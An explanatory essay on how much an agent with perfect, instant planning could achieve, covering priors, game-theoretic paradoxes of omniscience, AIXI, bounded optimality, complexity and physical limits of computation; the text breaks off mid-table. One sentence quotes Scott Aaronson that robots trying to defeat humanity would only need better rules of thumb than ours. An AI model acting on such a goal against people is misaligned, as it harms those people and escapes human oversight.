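# How much could an agent with perfect plans achieve in the physical world?

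## The question and the ideas it needs

A planning oracle is an imaginary device that takes a goal and the available information and instantly returns the best strategy for reaching the goal. Real agents, whether people, organisations or machines, spend time and energy working out what to do, but the oracle's owner does not. If the owner still cannot achieve something, the reason must be something other than slow or poor thinking. This form of the question comes from a September 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A writer with a doctorate in physics, who posts there as dr_s, supposed that someone had such a device and asked, "how well does that oracle perform?"

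dr_s started the thread *measure of complexity allowed by the laws of the universe* to ask whether anybody had a theory that tells us which kinds of thing the laws of nature allow to exist. He thought that the risks from very capable AI depend a good deal on the answer. A rocket to the Moon is certainly possible. He guessed that a gene therapy that keeps people young until 300 is probably possible too, though nobody knows how hard it would be. A gas that is deadly to people called Mark and harmless to everybody else is probably impossible.

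One commenter replied with complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Those classes describe what a computer can work out, but dr_s was asking how far problem-solving helps anyone affect the world, a question he linked to his earlier work on observation and control. He answered that some things must be outright impossible. For example, three atoms can form only a limited number of stable molecules, however clever the agent combining them is.

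Thermodynamics limits what machines can do, but dr_s called those limits "ridiculously permissive". Carnot's limit caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into work at 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), which is one half for an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin. Every machine that anyone might hope for or fear can obey this limit, so it does little to narrow down which of them could exist. dr_s wanted tighter bounds, though he did not claim that a theory of them existed. Another commenter told him that graduate textbooks already cover the matter at known scales of energy and size, and that nobody can answer it beyond those scales. dr_s, who had taken the relevant courses, replied that the answer may well follow from textbook physics, but that he had found nobody who had worked it out. That seems right, and the oracle helps because it turns a vague question about future technology into one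 that people can study task by task.

### What the oracle is not

In *Essay on probabilities*, published in 1814, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon. The planning oracle has the demon's power of analysis but lacks its data.

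The planning oracle lacks the demon's vast knowledge of the present. Influences from outside can reach the Earth at the speed of light, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out, so to settle what happens here over the next month the demon needs the state of everything within a light-month, a sphere with a radius of nearly 800 billion kilometres. The same entry argues that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. This objection doesn't apply to the planning oracle, which is assumed to have unlimited computing power, but the oracle would still need the data.

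Sometimes only analysis is missing. In Laplace's example, astronomers had sightings of one comet from 1531, 1607 and 1682, and Newton's law of gravity. They still had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet's path, and after "immense calculations" Alexis Clairaut forecast its 1759 return to within about a month. A planning oracle given the same sightings would have saved him the labour, but it could not have predicted the date without them.

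Laplace's demon also foresees events without acting on them. The opposite mistake is to confuse a planning oracle with a machine that grants wishes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an "Outcome Pump", a fictional device that resets time unless the outcome its user specified occurs. If the user sets it to reset 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1, though the user has only stated a wish. If the owner of a planning oracle needs tails from a fair coin that someone else tosses, she gets it half the time, because no action available to her changes the toss.

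In Yudkowsky's story, a person in a wheelchair wants his mother out of a burning building. The Pump grants the wish by blowing up the building, which moves her away from its centre. A planning oracle could only tell him whom to phone and what to shout. Yudkowsky wanted to show how much a stated wish leaves out, and his warning also applies to the oracle. Its strategy is the best one for the goal its owner stated, which may differ from what the owner wanted.

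### A lost key in a dark house

The power is out, and a woman has lost her key somewhere at home. She is the *agent*. The *environment* is everything outside her that she can affect or observe, which here means the rooms, the furniture, the key and the dark. Her *actions* are the searches she can make, her *observations* are what she sees and feels as she searches, and her *goal* is to have the key in her hand as soon as possible.

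Say she thinks there is a 20% chance that the key is in her coat pocket, a 30% chance that it is in the kitchen and a 50% chance that it is in the living room. Her probabilities before she observes anything are her *prior*. The coat takes one minute to search, the kitchen three and the living room ten. Suppose for now that she always finds the key if she searches the right place.

A *policy* is a complete rule that specifies an action for every possible history of observations. "Coat, then kitchen, then living room, until the key turns up" is a policy. The history matters because a dark hall looks the same before and after she has searched the coat, so if she followed a rule based only on her present view, she would keep searching the same pocket. History can also matter in *bandit* problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. *Information-directed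 sampling for bandits* (2025) explains that an agent that cannot see the state of its environment has to keep some memory of its past actions and observations.

Many people would start with the living room, since the key is most likely to be there. That turns out to be the wrong place to start. The best rule, which Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, sets out with its proof, is to look next wherever the chance of finding the thing *per minute of searching* is highest. The coat offers 20% per minute, the kitchen 10% and the living room only 5%, so she should take them in that order. The *expected value* of a policy is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Here the result is a search time, and the average is

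0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 14 = 8.4 minutes.

Searching the living room first, then the kitchen and the coat, takes 11.7 minutes on average. A planning oracle would therefore return the policy that begins with the coat, which is faster on average. On half of all such nights, though, the key is in the living room, and someone who happened to start there would finish four minutes before the oracle's owner. Because luck can decide any single night, the oracle's performance has to be judged by its average result. Murphy (2024) uses the same standard in *Reinforcement Learning*, defining the best policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

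A searcher in the dark can miss a key that is there. Lidbetter's rule also covers this case, provided that she updates her probabilities after each failed look. If the key has a 50% chance of being in the living room, and a look there would find it only half the time, then the chance that it is there and she misses it is 25%. The chance that it is in one of the other two places is 50%. After a failed look, the living room's probability is therefore 25 out of 75, or one third, and she may have to search there again.

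### Three versions of the oracle

How well the oracle does depends heavily on what its owner can tell it. The best-informed version knows both the laws of the environment and its present state, so it is Laplace's demon acting as an adviser. It knows where the key is, and the woman walks straight there in, say, half a minute. But if the key is in a friend's car a hundred kilometres away, even this oracle can't get it to her within the minute. And if the laws themselves involve chance, some outcomes remain uncertain.

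A weaker oracle knows only the laws. In the dark house, it knows how long each search takes, how often a search misses the keys, and how often keys end up in each place. This oracle needs 8.4 minutes. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that chooses which product to suggest to each customer. If the shop knows in advance how likely customers are to respond to each suggestion, finding the best policy is basically a planning problem. An agent with perfect plans can solve it, although any particular customer may still leave without buying.

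The oracle that starts with the least knowledge must learn the laws and the state together. Suppose the woman has borrowed a torch that is equally likely to be good or weak. A good torch always reveals a key that is there, and a weak one does so half the time. She searches the living room and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the key is there falls from 50% to 20%, and the chance that the torch is weak rises from 50% to 60%. One search has changed her beliefs about both the state (where the key is) and the laws (how well searching works), but she cannot tell from it alone whether the key is elsewhere or the torch failed to reveal it.

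She could test the torch by dropping a coin on the floor and seeing whether the beam picks it out. The test takes time and doesn't find the key, but it may save a wasted search later. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the same dilemma for a shop that does not know its customers. The shop can show whatever it currently expects to sell best, or try something that may sell worse but reveal more about what customers want. A policy that strikes this balance perfectly, given a prior over all the environments the agent might be in, is called "Bayes-optimal". Computing one is typically intractable, as *EUBRL* (2025) notes, because there are too many situations and states of belief to list. A planning oracle would provide the policy immediately, but how good the policy is would still depend on the prior. This is true even in the most ambitious case, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent AIXI,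 which plans over every computable environment.

### Ceilings and headroom

The *ceiling* of a task is the best average result that any policy can reach, given fixed information, actions and rules. In the dark house, the ceiling is 8.4 minutes for someone who knows only the odds and half a minute for someone who knows where the key is, so no single number describes what perfect planning can do there. The ceiling depends on the available actions as much as on the information. If the woman can fetch a lantern from next door, the ceiling already allows for that trip whenever it is worth making. If she cannot, having a lantern would make it a different task with a different ceiling. People arguing about how far intelligence can go tend not to state which actions are available, and two of them may disagree only because they assume different ones.

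*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, questions the common assumption that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, would find ample headroom almost everywhere. Heninger and Johnson argue that a task may have little headroom because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, where careful play never loses. The ceiling may also be so low that nobody can do the task well, as with calling a fair coin before the toss. They accept that many other tasks have ample headroom. The key search has no headroom, because a person with a pencil can find the best order in a minute, but a householder who starts with the living room could still gain 3.3 minutes.

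### Measuring uncertainty with a coin and a die

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a state is, in bits. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the amount you learn from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Entropy is lower when the odds are uneven. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads is usually right. The woman's prior over her three hiding places has an entropy of about 1.49 bits.

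*Mutual information* measures how many bits someone learns about one quantity by seeing another. It equals the entropy of the first quantity minus the average entropy that remains after seeing the second. Suppose a friend rolls a die out of sight, then lays a coin on the table, heads up if the roll was even and tails up if it was odd. Seeing the coin leaves three possible faces, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the coin reveals 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit about the die. It would reveal only 0.53 bits if the friend laid it the wrong way up by mistake one time in ten, and nothing if she tossed it instead.

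Bits measure how much an observation reveals, not how useful it is. The friend's coin gives one full bit about the die, but it is useless to someone who can bet only on a six at even odds, because the chance of a six is still only one in three when the roll is known to be even. The same bit would be valuable to someone betting on whether the roll is odd or even.

An agent with perfect plans still faces several kinds of limits. The first question is when the oracle's result is an upper limit for real agents, and the second is how much an agent gains when calculation takes no resources. The remaining questions are about the limits themselves: how much control each bit of observation adds, whether small uncertainties grow too fast for any planner to predict the outcome, how much evidence and time an agent needs to learn the laws of its environment by experiment, and how energy, delay, matter,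 rules and other people restrict what its plans can achieve.

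## When the oracle's result is an upper limit for real agents

If a real agent and the owner of a planning oracle have the same information, actions, environment, goal and prior, the real agent cannot do better on average. The proof takes a few lines. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined the value of a policy f as its average result over all the environments E that an agent might face, each weighted by its probability p(E):

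V(f) = Σ p(E) × V(f, E).

The oracle returns f*, the policy with the highest value V. Any real agent also follows a policy f, whatever brain, computer or staff it uses to think. This policy is what the agent does after each possible history of observations, including doing nothing while it is still thinking. Since f was among the oracle's options, V(f) ≤ V(f*). Choosing actions at random can't raise the limit, because a randomised policy is a mixture of policies that each score at most V(f*).

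In the dark house, anyone who shares the woman's odds and search times needs at least 8.4 minutes on average to find the key, even with a supercomputer. More thinking can at most match the oracle's result. This argument is very simple, but it doesn't establish how high the upper limit is. Most of the difficulty is in the conditions, because each of them can fail.

### The limit is an average under the prior

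Suppose a prize is in either a red box or a blue box. A lamp lights up red or blue to indicate which box has the prize, and it is right 80% of the time whichever box that is. The oracle's prior gives each box a 50% chance. Its best policy is to pick the box the lamp indicates, which wins 80% of the time. Always picking red would win only 50% of the time under this prior.

But suppose the person who hides the prize chooses the red box 90% of the time. The oracle's owner follows the lamp and still wins 80% of the time, while a simple agent that ignores the lamp and always picks red wins 90%. The simple agent does better because its habit suits this world, not because it plans better. The same habit would win only 10% of the time if the hider favoured blue as strongly. With a prior of 90% for red, the oracle would also have recommended always picking red, because even after a blue light the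 chance of red would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

The limit therefore holds on average over the worlds that the prior allows, but a cruder agent may win more than the oracle in a particular world. If the agent picks red because it has watched the hider before, the comparison fails for another reason, since the agent has information that the oracle lacks.

Repetition often corrects a poor prior. Suppose that, under the oracle's prior, the hider is equally likely to be one who chooses red 90% of the time or one who chooses blue 90% of the time, and that the owner sees where the prize was after each round. If the first prize is in the red box, the chance of red in the next round rises to 82%, which is just enough to outweigh a blue light. But if the prior treats every round as a fair coin toss, the chance of red before the light is seen stays at 50%, even after a thousand red prizes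 in a row.

An agent may never learn the truth even if its prior allows for it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) discusses environments in which one wrong action means a permanent loss. If the owner thinks a third box may well hold a bomb, the best policy under her prior may be to leave it shut forever, even if it holds a fortune. She then never gets the evidence that would change her mind.

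### Sensors and helpers

The limit still applies to an agent that builds a better sensor or recruits a friend, as long as the oracle's owner could have done the same. The policies that the oracle compares already include such steps, just as they include the trip to fetch a lantern.

Suppose again that the prior is even, and that the prize is worth £100. For £5 a time, anyone can make the lamp light up again, with an independent 80% chance of being right. Buying just one more reading doesn't improve the chance of winning, because if it agrees with the first, the choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, the boxes are equally likely to hold the prize. Someone who looks only one reading ahead therefore never pays, and averages £80. The best policy is to keep paying until one colour has come up two more times than the other. That wins 94% of the time and needs about 1.9 extra readings on average,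 which leaves about £84 after costs. The oracle would return this policy at once, and a patient person could also find it on paper, but nobody can do better on average with this lamp at this price.

The limit fails when the real agent has something the oracle's owner could not have had. A hundred bricklayers will finish a long wall before one person with a planning oracle does, if she cannot hire any bricklayers.

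### When other players know about the oracle

The proof also assumes that the environment reacts only to what an agent does, not to how it decides. This is a safe assumption for weather and locks, but people may treat someone differently because they know how she makes decisions.

In *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, the political scientist Steven Brams (2007) used game theory to ask how an omniscient being would fare against ordinary people. In one of his games, Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can turn away or go straight. The numbers below rank each driver's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Ann's number first.

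| | Bob turns | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann turns** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann can foresee Bob's choice, and Bob knows that she will always make the best reply to it. If he goes straight, she will turn, because turning gets her 2 and going straight gets her only 1, and he will get 4. If he turns, she will go straight, and he will get only 2. Bob therefore goes straight, and Ann gets 2. Now suppose Ann's steering jams before the start, and Bob can see this. She can only go straight, so he turns, and she gets 4, which is more than she got when she could foresee his choice and make the best reply.

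Brams called this the paradox of omniscience, and he found the same weakness in five other games. Ann doesn't need foresight to fall into the trap. If Bob throws his steering wheel out of the window before Ann consults a planning oracle, the oracle's best plan is for her to turn. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, concludes that omniscience helps in some games and hurts in others. The trap depends on an outcome that both players want to avoid, so it doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where one player's loss is always the other's gain.

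The proof assumes that both versions of Ann face the same environment, but here Bob goes straight if Ann has an oracle and turns if her steering is jammed. If Bob's behaviour were fixed, Ann could still do no better than her best reply to it.

Knowledge can also do harm by preventing a deal, as *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Jack Hirshleifer, 1971) points out. Suppose frost will ruin one of two orchards, with equal odds for each, and the other will earn £100,000. The two growers can agree to share the income, which guarantees each £50,000. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the lucky grower will refuse, so before the forecast each grower faces an even chance of £100,000 or nothing. Her average income is the same, but if her satisfaction rises with the square root of her income in thousands, her average satisfaction falls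 from about 7.1 to 5. Neither grower can use the forecast to save her trees, so it has no benefit to offset this loss.

The deal would also fail if one grower had an oracle that could work out the forecast from public weather data and the other knew it, because he would suspect that she offers to share only when her own trees will freeze. A backgammon player has a similar problem if everyone knows she owns an oracle. A decent player who wins 60% of his games at £10 a game earns £2 a game on average. She would win more often, but she earns nothing if nobody will bet against her.

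Two perfect planners can even do worse against each other than two limited ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player who cooperated gets 0. If both know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, defecting is best in the last round, because the other player cannot respond afterwards. That makes defecting best in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Perfect planners therefore get 100 points each, although steady cooperation would have given them 300. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. As long as that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, a stable and nearly cooperative outcome exists.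 In the simplest case, a machine has fewer states than there are rounds, so it cannot count far enough to know which round is the last.

### Committing in advance

One could reply that Ann consulted the oracle too late. If she had consulted it before the race, and had been able to wreck her own steering in front of Bob, it would have recommended doing so and she would have got 4. A policy is a complete rule, so the oracle can recommend "go straight whatever Bob does". If Bob reacts only to the policy that Ann follows, the proof works again, because she can follow any policy that a real agent might.

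This reply covers many cases, but it works only if Ann can bind herself in a way Bob can check. He has to believe that she won't consult the device again at the last second, which is hard to prove when she can do so instantly and without effort. Bob may also commit first. If both have oracles and wreck their steering at the same moment, they crash and get 1 each. The backgammon players may also refuse to bet no matter what the owner promises, because they object to the oracle itself, a suspicion an ordinary player doesn't face.

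Brams thought he could resolve the paradox with his "theory of moves", in which players may move again after their first choices. Jordan argues that it can't be resolved in what he calls normal games. Part of this disagreement seems to be about which game the two players are playing, because allowing further moves changes what each can do. The oracle's result is a reliable upper limit wherever the environment doesn't respond to how an agent thinks, which includes most of nature and anyone who doesn't know about the oracle, but it is much less reliable among people who do know.

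### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

The proof works for any prior and any set of environments. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the case where the set contains every environment that a computer program could generate. AIXI starts by giving each environment a probability based on the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments are more likely. After every observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account everything it might observe and do later.

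Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a score for the intelligence of any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ ranges over the computable environments, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's average reward in μ. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI is defined to maximize this score, so no agent can score higher, just as no policy can do better than the oracle's.

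Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat AIXI as the end point of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, but they note that it does not get the highest reward in every environment. A more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests, much as the agent that always picks red can beat the oracle.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used two games to explain the idea of maximum intelligence. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, no agent could be more intelligent than one that plays perfectly, and perfect play is easy to learn. Chess also has a best strategy, but calculating it is infeasible, so players can only approach it. AIXI is further out of reach than perfect chess, because no computer of any size could run it exactly. Hutter doubted that humans are already near the maximum, but he could not rule it out.

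AIXI is uncomputable, which critics often raise as an objection. This matters less for an upper limit than for a design, since an upper limit can be valid even if nobody ever reaches it. It does mean that nobody can calculate the maximum score or measure how far below it a person or a machine falls. Algorithms that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily.

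The choice of prior is a more serious problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on which universal machine runs the program. A fixed interpreter can translate between any two such languages and adds only a constant to every length, so theorists often ignore the difference. But a 100-bit interpreter can change a world's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Enough evidence will outweigh even that, but a short-lived agent may not see enough.

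*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world, any fixed deterministic policy is optimal under some prior. The prior only has to treat any departure from the policy as strong evidence of a world with terrible rewards. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Calling an agent "optimal" therefore tells us very little unless we also know its prior.

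Genewein and colleagues mention a related complaint, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for machines that have to be useful in ours. Narrowing the set of worlds would help, but it requires strong assumptions about our world, which I would be cautious about adding.

### Agents that are part of the world they model

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", an agent that assumes it is outside the world it acts on. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to rewrite her mind. A real computer is part of its environment, so a power cut can stop its calculations and a rival can alter them.

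This separation also causes a problem when AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include such a world. The usual guarantee that its predictions will become accurate then no longer applies.

An easy fix, having the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence, can fail even in a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter proved this for an environment that returns the agent's last action as its next observation. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of this rule. The proof relies on sequences that no program could generate, and the agent might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that a standard correction to the probabilities lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment.

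The more general difficulty is called the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian agent learns to predict other players if its prior gives their actual policies nonzero probability. Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply to such a player is a policy of the same kind, so each player's prior includes the other's actual policy. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may be a policy that neither prior includes. Adding that policy to one player's prior changes her own best reply, which may then be missing from the other player's prior.

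Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a *reflective oracle*, which differs from a planning oracle. It determines whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program can consult the same oracle. A program that checks which output is more likely and then produces the other would contradict any fixed answer, so the oracle answers it at random, with even odds, which makes both outputs equally likely. The researchers used the oracle to build a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best replies of agents who reason about the whole set. A computer can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but nobody can tell how long it must run to get close enough.

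Meulemans and colleagues went further and included the agent in its own model. Their agent considers whole universes that contain itself and everyone else, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It can therefore take into account that similar agents tend to act alike. The effect is clearest when two identical copies of an agent play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each copy treats the other's choice as fixed, both defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does, and each gets 1 point. They cooperate and get 3 points each if they treat their own choice as evidence about the other's.

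Orthodox decision theorists reply that defecting is still rational because neither copy's choice causes the other's. A planning oracle would need a rule for settling this dispute before it could identify the best action, so the upper limit for agents with copies depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy.

These repairs let ideal agents model one another consistently, but they don't guarantee good results. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe settle into behaviour that is nearly best given their own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about actions they never try. Leike and colleagues get closer to a guarantee with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Groups of these agents come close to a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain much by changing policy alone.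 But Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration can do an agent permanent damage. How an agent could safely rewrite its own decision-making is also an open problem.

### The best program for a given machine

All of these ideal agents plan instantly. In the dark house, a woman who takes four minutes to work out the best order will need 12.4 minutes in total, on average, to find the key. The householder who starts with the living room without planning needs only 11.7. The better plan saves time only if the woman can work it out in less than 3.3 minutes.

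Russell and Subramanian defined a standard for real machines that accounts for limited computing time. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program its machine can run for the environments it is likely to face. The comparison is only among policies that some program on that machine can carry out in time. A computable policy can therefore be excluded because the machine would take too long to work out what to do.

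Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. A machine with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected result under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal, although they could not say which one it is. The standard is reachable by definition, but finding a program that meets it may be very hard.

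For simpler machines they could work out the answer. Their main example is an automated mail sorter, which has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the deadline is known, the machine should simply run the best procedure that will finish in time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the choice is harder. Running the first procedure and then the second gives an average of

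0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25,

because the deadline has a 50% chance of falling after the first has finished but before the second has, and a 30% chance of falling after both. Going straight to the second procedure does equally well, and no other order does better. A planning oracle that gave the third procedure's answer immediately would earn 0.7. The whole difference of 0.45 comes from the time that the machine needs to calculate.

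## What free calculation would and would not give

The mail sorter loses more than half of its possible earnings to calculation, and it has only three procedures to choose from. Most tasks have far too many policies for a real agent to compare, so a planning oracle saves its owner an enormous amount of work. The owner's results may improve much less, because a real agent can often find an almost equally good plan with a tiny fraction of the effort, and no amount of calculation can determine a fact that the available information leaves open.

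### How hard optimal planning is

Suppose a gardener decides each morning whether to water a plant, and sees each evening whether its leaves droop. The right choice depends on how damp the soil is around the roots, which she can't see. Over ten days, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different histories of observations after which she may have to decide. A policy gives a yes or no for each history, so she has 2^1,023 policies to choose from, or about 10^308, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

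She can avoid comparing them one by one by treating the possible histories as branches of a tree, working back from the last day, and keeping only the better action at each point. With two actions and two possible sights, each branch splits into four every day, giving about a million branches after ten days and about 10^30 after fifty. This method needs little memory, because she can follow one branch at a time, but the time it takes grows *exponentially*, multiplying by four with every extra day.

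Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the time or memory they need grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in *polynomial* time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden states over a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is in PSPACE, and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Few researchers expect such a method to exist.

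Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect chess play on ever larger boards takes exponential time, and no later discovery can change that. Their theorem doesn't cover the ordinary 64-square board, which has a finite number of positions, so someone could in principle list the best move for each in a very long table.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that when planning has no fixed end, no program can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. A faster computer doesn't help with *undecidable* problems like this, because every program will answer some cases wrongly or never finish. A planning oracle would therefore have to be more than an infinitely fast computer, as would AIXI, which is uncomputable.

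The undecidability matters less to an agent that cares more about the near future. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, rewards after the first 1,000 steps make up at most about 0.004% of the greatest possible total. The agent can ignore those later steps, though planning even 1,000 steps ahead may be far too slow.

### How fast a computer could be

Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But the gardener's search tree also grows fourfold with each extra day she plans for. If she plans by searching that tree, a year of progress at this rate lets her plan one day further ahead for the same money.

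Physics also sets limits on computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a kilowatt-hour is enough for at most about 10²⁷ erasures. A machine that reversed its steps instead of erasing anything could in principle avoid releasing this heat.

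Hans Bremermann found that no machine made of matter can process more than about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of its mass (mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant). At that rate, according to the blog post *Transcomputational Problems*, a computer the size of the Earth could have processed 10^93 bits over the Earth's whole age. Bremermann concluded in 1962 that problems with vast numbers of possibilities "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity".

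In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a similar figure of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram. A computer that fast would have turned its entire mass into energy and would run at several hundred million degrees. The largest supercomputers, which weigh hundreds of tonnes, perform around 10^18 operations per second. Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out infinite computation in a finite time, but points out that today's computers are very far from the limits.

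Chess has about 10^44 possible positions. At 1,000 operations per position, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could list them all in about a fifth of a millisecond. Go has about 10^170 positions. Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed only about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, so listing every Go position would take about 10^50 times as many, even at one operation each. The planning oracle would play perfect Go, but no physical machine could learn to do so by listing positions.

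Listing the chess positions would not solve the game either. The usual method works backward from the checkmates and has to store a result for every position. Lloyd's ultimate computer can hold only about 10^31 bits per kilogram, so storing one bit per position would take 10^13 kilograms of it, about the mass of a rock two kilometres across.

A better method can matter more than better hardware. *Transcomputational Problems* repeats a story from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak about his first program, which was meant to find a knight's tour (a route that takes a knight to every square of a chessboard once). He had written it to try every move at every step, and realised before he ran it that it would take about 10^25 years. But an 1823 rule of always moving to the square with the fewest onward moves usually finds a tour on the first attempt.

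Some problems have no such shortcut. The same post cites a theorem by Larry Stockmeyer about a certain class of logical formulas that fit into 640 characters. Any circuit that can decide all of them must have more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a small program might still decide every formula that anybody could ever produce, since people will only ever produce a tiny fraction of them.

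### When a nearly perfect plan is good enough

The writer Gwern argues this last point in general terms in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He was replying to people such as Ramez Naam, who had argued that most interesting problems get so much harder as they grow that even a very intelligent machine would get only slightly further than people do. Gwern answered that theorems about hardness mostly concern exact solutions in the worst case. An agent with a practical goal can exploit the typical case, accept an approximate answer or change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees badly can follow lines painted on the floor.

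His best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method. Even so, programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. If a 10,000-kilometre delivery route were that close to the best, a planning oracle could shorten it by less than five kilometres.

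*10 quick takes about AGI* also argues that a single case may contain some regularity that a solver can use, even when the general problem is hard. Real agents also compete with one another rather than with an oracle. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI*, the LessWrong page for Gwern's essay, thought that Gwern had gone too far and that complexity is a decent guide to real difficulty, especially for average cases and approximate answers. For example, sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both.

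Computational chemistry is a good test of this, because approximations there can take a lot of computation and still be inaccurate. Suppose an engineer wants to know the *band gap* of a new material, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which affects the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. The Schrödinger equation gives the answer in principle, but to describe N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction, a computer has to store K^(3N) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total, so even a grid with only ten points in each direction requires 10^84 numbers.

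Physicists therefore use approximations. A cheap one, the local density approximation (LDA), takes time that grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and a more accurate one called GW grows with the fourth power. If 100 electrons take one minute with the first method and 100 minutes with the second, larger systems take roughly this long on the same machine:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
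| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

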